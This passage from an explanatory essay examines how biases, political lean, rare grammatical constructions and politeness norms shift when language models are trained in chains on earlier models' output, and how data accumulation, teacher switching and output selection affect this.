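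Some gender stereotypes within professions grew in the chain that continued the latest model with human openings. The model was 9 points less accurate on male nurses than on female ones at the start and 43 points less accurate by generation 5. For attorneys, the advantage of men's biographies grew from 21 to 49 points. The gap for interior designers widened from 30 points to 49 but ended at 21.

Perplexity, the usual indicator, measures how badly a model predicts text. It improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the same chain, so a developer watching it would have seen nothing wrong. But Proskurina and colleagues computed it on the text each model had just trained on, which may simply have become more predictable. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell from 42.1 to 32.1 percent. The gap rose in generation 1, before these scores had fallen noticeably, but its biggest jump came after they had dropped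 nearly 7 points. With human text alone, the scores fell almost as far while the gap stayed flat. Neither perplexity nor a knowledge test can therefore replace a direct test of the norm.

### When a chain reduces or reverses a bias

Amplification isn't the only possible outcome. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations that resemble the internet more closely. Each generation added its model's posts and newly sampled human posts to a growing pool. The next generation trained a fresh base model on a random sample from the pool. Each base model had 1 to 2 billion parameters and was picked from four model families.

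For the political test, they sorted tweets by American senators into left-wing and right-wing sets and mixed them in five proportions. Mixes that started at either extreme became more moderate. A moderately left-wing mix moved further left, and a moderately right-wing mix crossed over to the left. Neutral tweets became more common and the most partisan ones rarer, though the tweets were still about politics.

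Kovač and colleagues treat these as three different regimes, but a single resting point slightly to the left of neutral would explain all of them. A chain that starts further from neutral than the resting point moves inwards, one that starts between the two moves further left, and one that starts just to the right of neutral crosses it. Iterated learning predicts this pattern. "Amplification" can therefore reflect where a chain started as much as what the models did. GPT-2's chain moved to the right, so the resting point may differ between models, or between news articles and tweets.

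Kovač and colleagues also asked which human data best resist change. They divided text from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each, one with a quarter of the training data synthetic and the other with an eighth. Clusters with varied vocabulary lost more quality and diversity, while clusters with varied meanings, or of higher quality, generally lost less. When models trained on all three sites at once, only 3 of the 21 significant effects crossed from one site to another. If norms follow the same pattern, a habit that builds up in synthetic forum posts might not spread to encyclopedia articles. That would be surprising given Conmy's results, where norms passed readily between subjects, but Kovač and colleagues didn't test norms across sites.

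On one set of tweets, quality and diversity fell very little when one sixteenth of the training data was synthetic. The loss grew at an eighth and a quarter, and levelled off when about half the data was synthetic.

### Which ways of speaking disappear first?

No long-chain experiment has measured politeness. The closest is a ten-generation study by Guo and colleagues, published in May 2026, which tracked 50 grammatical constructions through chains of LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B models. Each generation wrote 50,000 text continuations at temperature 0.8, with nucleus sampling at 95 percent. To produce the next generation, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original base model on those continuations. They ran each condition five times.

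| Type of construction | Examples | Average generation of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the discourse | "It was Anna who paid"; rhetorical questions | 4.2 |
| Morphological | Passives, comparatives | 6.1 |
| Syntactic | Simple sentences with an object | 8.7 |

"It was Anna who paid" makes sense only if someone might think that another person paid. The right way to refuse politely also depends on context. If context-dependent constructions disappear first, a convention such as taarof could disappear while the model's grammar still seems correct.

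The discourse-dependent constructions were also rarer, and frequency correlated strongly with survival (0.73), so rarity may explain much of the order. By generation 10, constructions in the rarest quarter kept 32 percent of their original variety, compared with 88 percent in the most common quarter. Stock phrases such as "thank you" and "I'm sorry" are very common in assistants' answers. Over generations, a student might therefore apologise at least as often while losing the rarer indirect forms that suit a particular relationship. The study used general web text rather than answers to users, so it can't show whether this happens.

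It also shows that a trend over a few generations may not continue. A measure of how closely similarity in form tracks similarity in meaning across sentences rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10, so an experiment that ended at generation 3 would have found only the improvement.

### Does keeping the old data prevent amplification?

A common objection to this is that no sensible developer discards human text and trains a model only on its predecessor's output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) points out that training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, presumably accumulating both human and synthetic text.

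Researchers trained successive generations of small language models on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones in the training data, errors on held-out stories increased. When the new stories were added to the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell. Extra data alone didn't explain this, because errors still rose, though more slowly, when an equally large training set contained only the latest model's stories.

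They proved a similar result for linear regression. If replacing the data adds one unit of error per generation, n generations add n units. With accumulation, generation i adds only about 1/i² units, because its data are a shrinking part of the whole, and the total can never exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The theorem concerns random error, which has no direction. A shared bias pushes the same way every time, so it needs a separate check. Applying accumulation to the two worked examples gives the following rates in the text of the tenth generation:

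| What each generation trains on | Drift example (starts at 50%) | Sharpening example (starts at 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 86% | 98% |
| Half human text, half the previous model's | 63%, settled | 66%, settled |
| All text so far, human and synthetic | 58%, settled | 69%, still rising |

Accumulating examples stops the drift after one step. The second learner combines its prior, the human examples and the first model's examples, so its estimate is (18 + 40 + 46.4)/180, or 58 percent again. But this works only if the number of training examples grows with the pool. If each learner draws only 80 examples from the pool, the estimate reaches 68 percent after ten generations and 76 percent after a hundred, because human text makes up less and less of the draw. Chazelle and Wang proved a similar result for languages, showing that a chain of learners can sustain what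 it teaches if training sessions get steadily longer.

Norms keep sharpening whether new synthetic text replaces the earlier data or is added to it, because each new batch is more one-sided than the pool it came from. Adding to the earlier data only slows the sharpening. The remedies are a constant supply of human text or a higher sampling temperature.

In these experiments, accumulating data was generally better at preventing collapse than at preserving every norm. In the GPT-2 study, the right-leaning share with accumulation was 42.7 percent at generation 10, far below the peak without it but still above the one-third share in the human articles. Kovač and colleagues accumulated data and added new human tweets in their chains, but the models' political lean still shifted. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulated pictures of faces, the output still varied in major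 features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. Rare customs may disappear in the same way.

Accumulation also preserves whatever the original corpus contained. In the language experiment, the "real" data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Keeping these stories in the training data protected later models from collapse, but it would also have preserved the plots the two teachers used most often.

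### Changing teachers and selecting outputs

Real chains of models also switch teachers, as the Olmo 3 recipe shows. If the chain in the apology example alternates between learners with prior means of 0.9 and 0.3, their different leanings partly cancel, and the apology rate ends up moving between about 0.57 and 0.63. If every developer's model leans towards 0.9, switching teachers has no effect, which is the problem of shared defaults again.

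Developers also select outputs, and selecting for usefulness can preserve structure. Guo and colleagues had a larger model score each passage on whether a reader could recover its content, and kept the best 70 percent. With this selection, the match between meaning and form was 0.48 at generation 10, compared with 0.31 without selection and 0.33 when they kept a random 70 percent. Selection also reduced the loss of irregular verb forms from 43 to 15 percent. But a selector biased toward a norm adds that bias in every round. A judge that increases the odds of an apology by a quarter each round would raise the apology rate from 50 to 90 percent in ten generations.

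*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) makes the related point that in chains without people, the text gradually comes to suit the models' preferences instead of human ones.

### Why smaller languages may be at greater risk

Even if chains in English turn out to be stable, chains in smaller languages might not be. *Position* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues that synthetic text can overwhelm a small body of human text more easily than a large one. Generating text is cheap everywhere, but collecting human text takes money that many communities lack. So synthetic text may make up a larger share of the text in a smaller language, even if there is less of it in total.

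In the apology example, the share of human text strongly affects where the norm settles. It settles at 59 percent if human text always makes up 90 percent of the examples, and at 79 percent if human text makes up 10 percent. If the learner also sees only 20 examples instead of 80, its prior has more influence and the norm settles at 86 percent. A multilingual model's prior may come largely from English, so its text in a small language could follow that language's grammar but show increasingly English manners.

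There is little direct evidence on this question. Jarvis and colleagues added GPT-2's output in several languages to human sentences and measured how predictable the mixture was to GPT-2. The distributions moved closer together, and Swedish and Polish changed most. They call the result preliminary, and it concerns predictability, not norms. They also consider objections: models may stabilise after some generations, users who request a particular language keep it from simply disappearing, and larger languages might suffer first if every language had the same synthetic share.

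If a community avoids synthetic text altogether, its language becomes a smaller part of what the next models learn from as models produce more text in other languages. Jarvis and colleagues think some communities may therefore have to generate synthetic text to stay represented, even though this adds the teacher's habits to a corpus that has little human writing to balance them.
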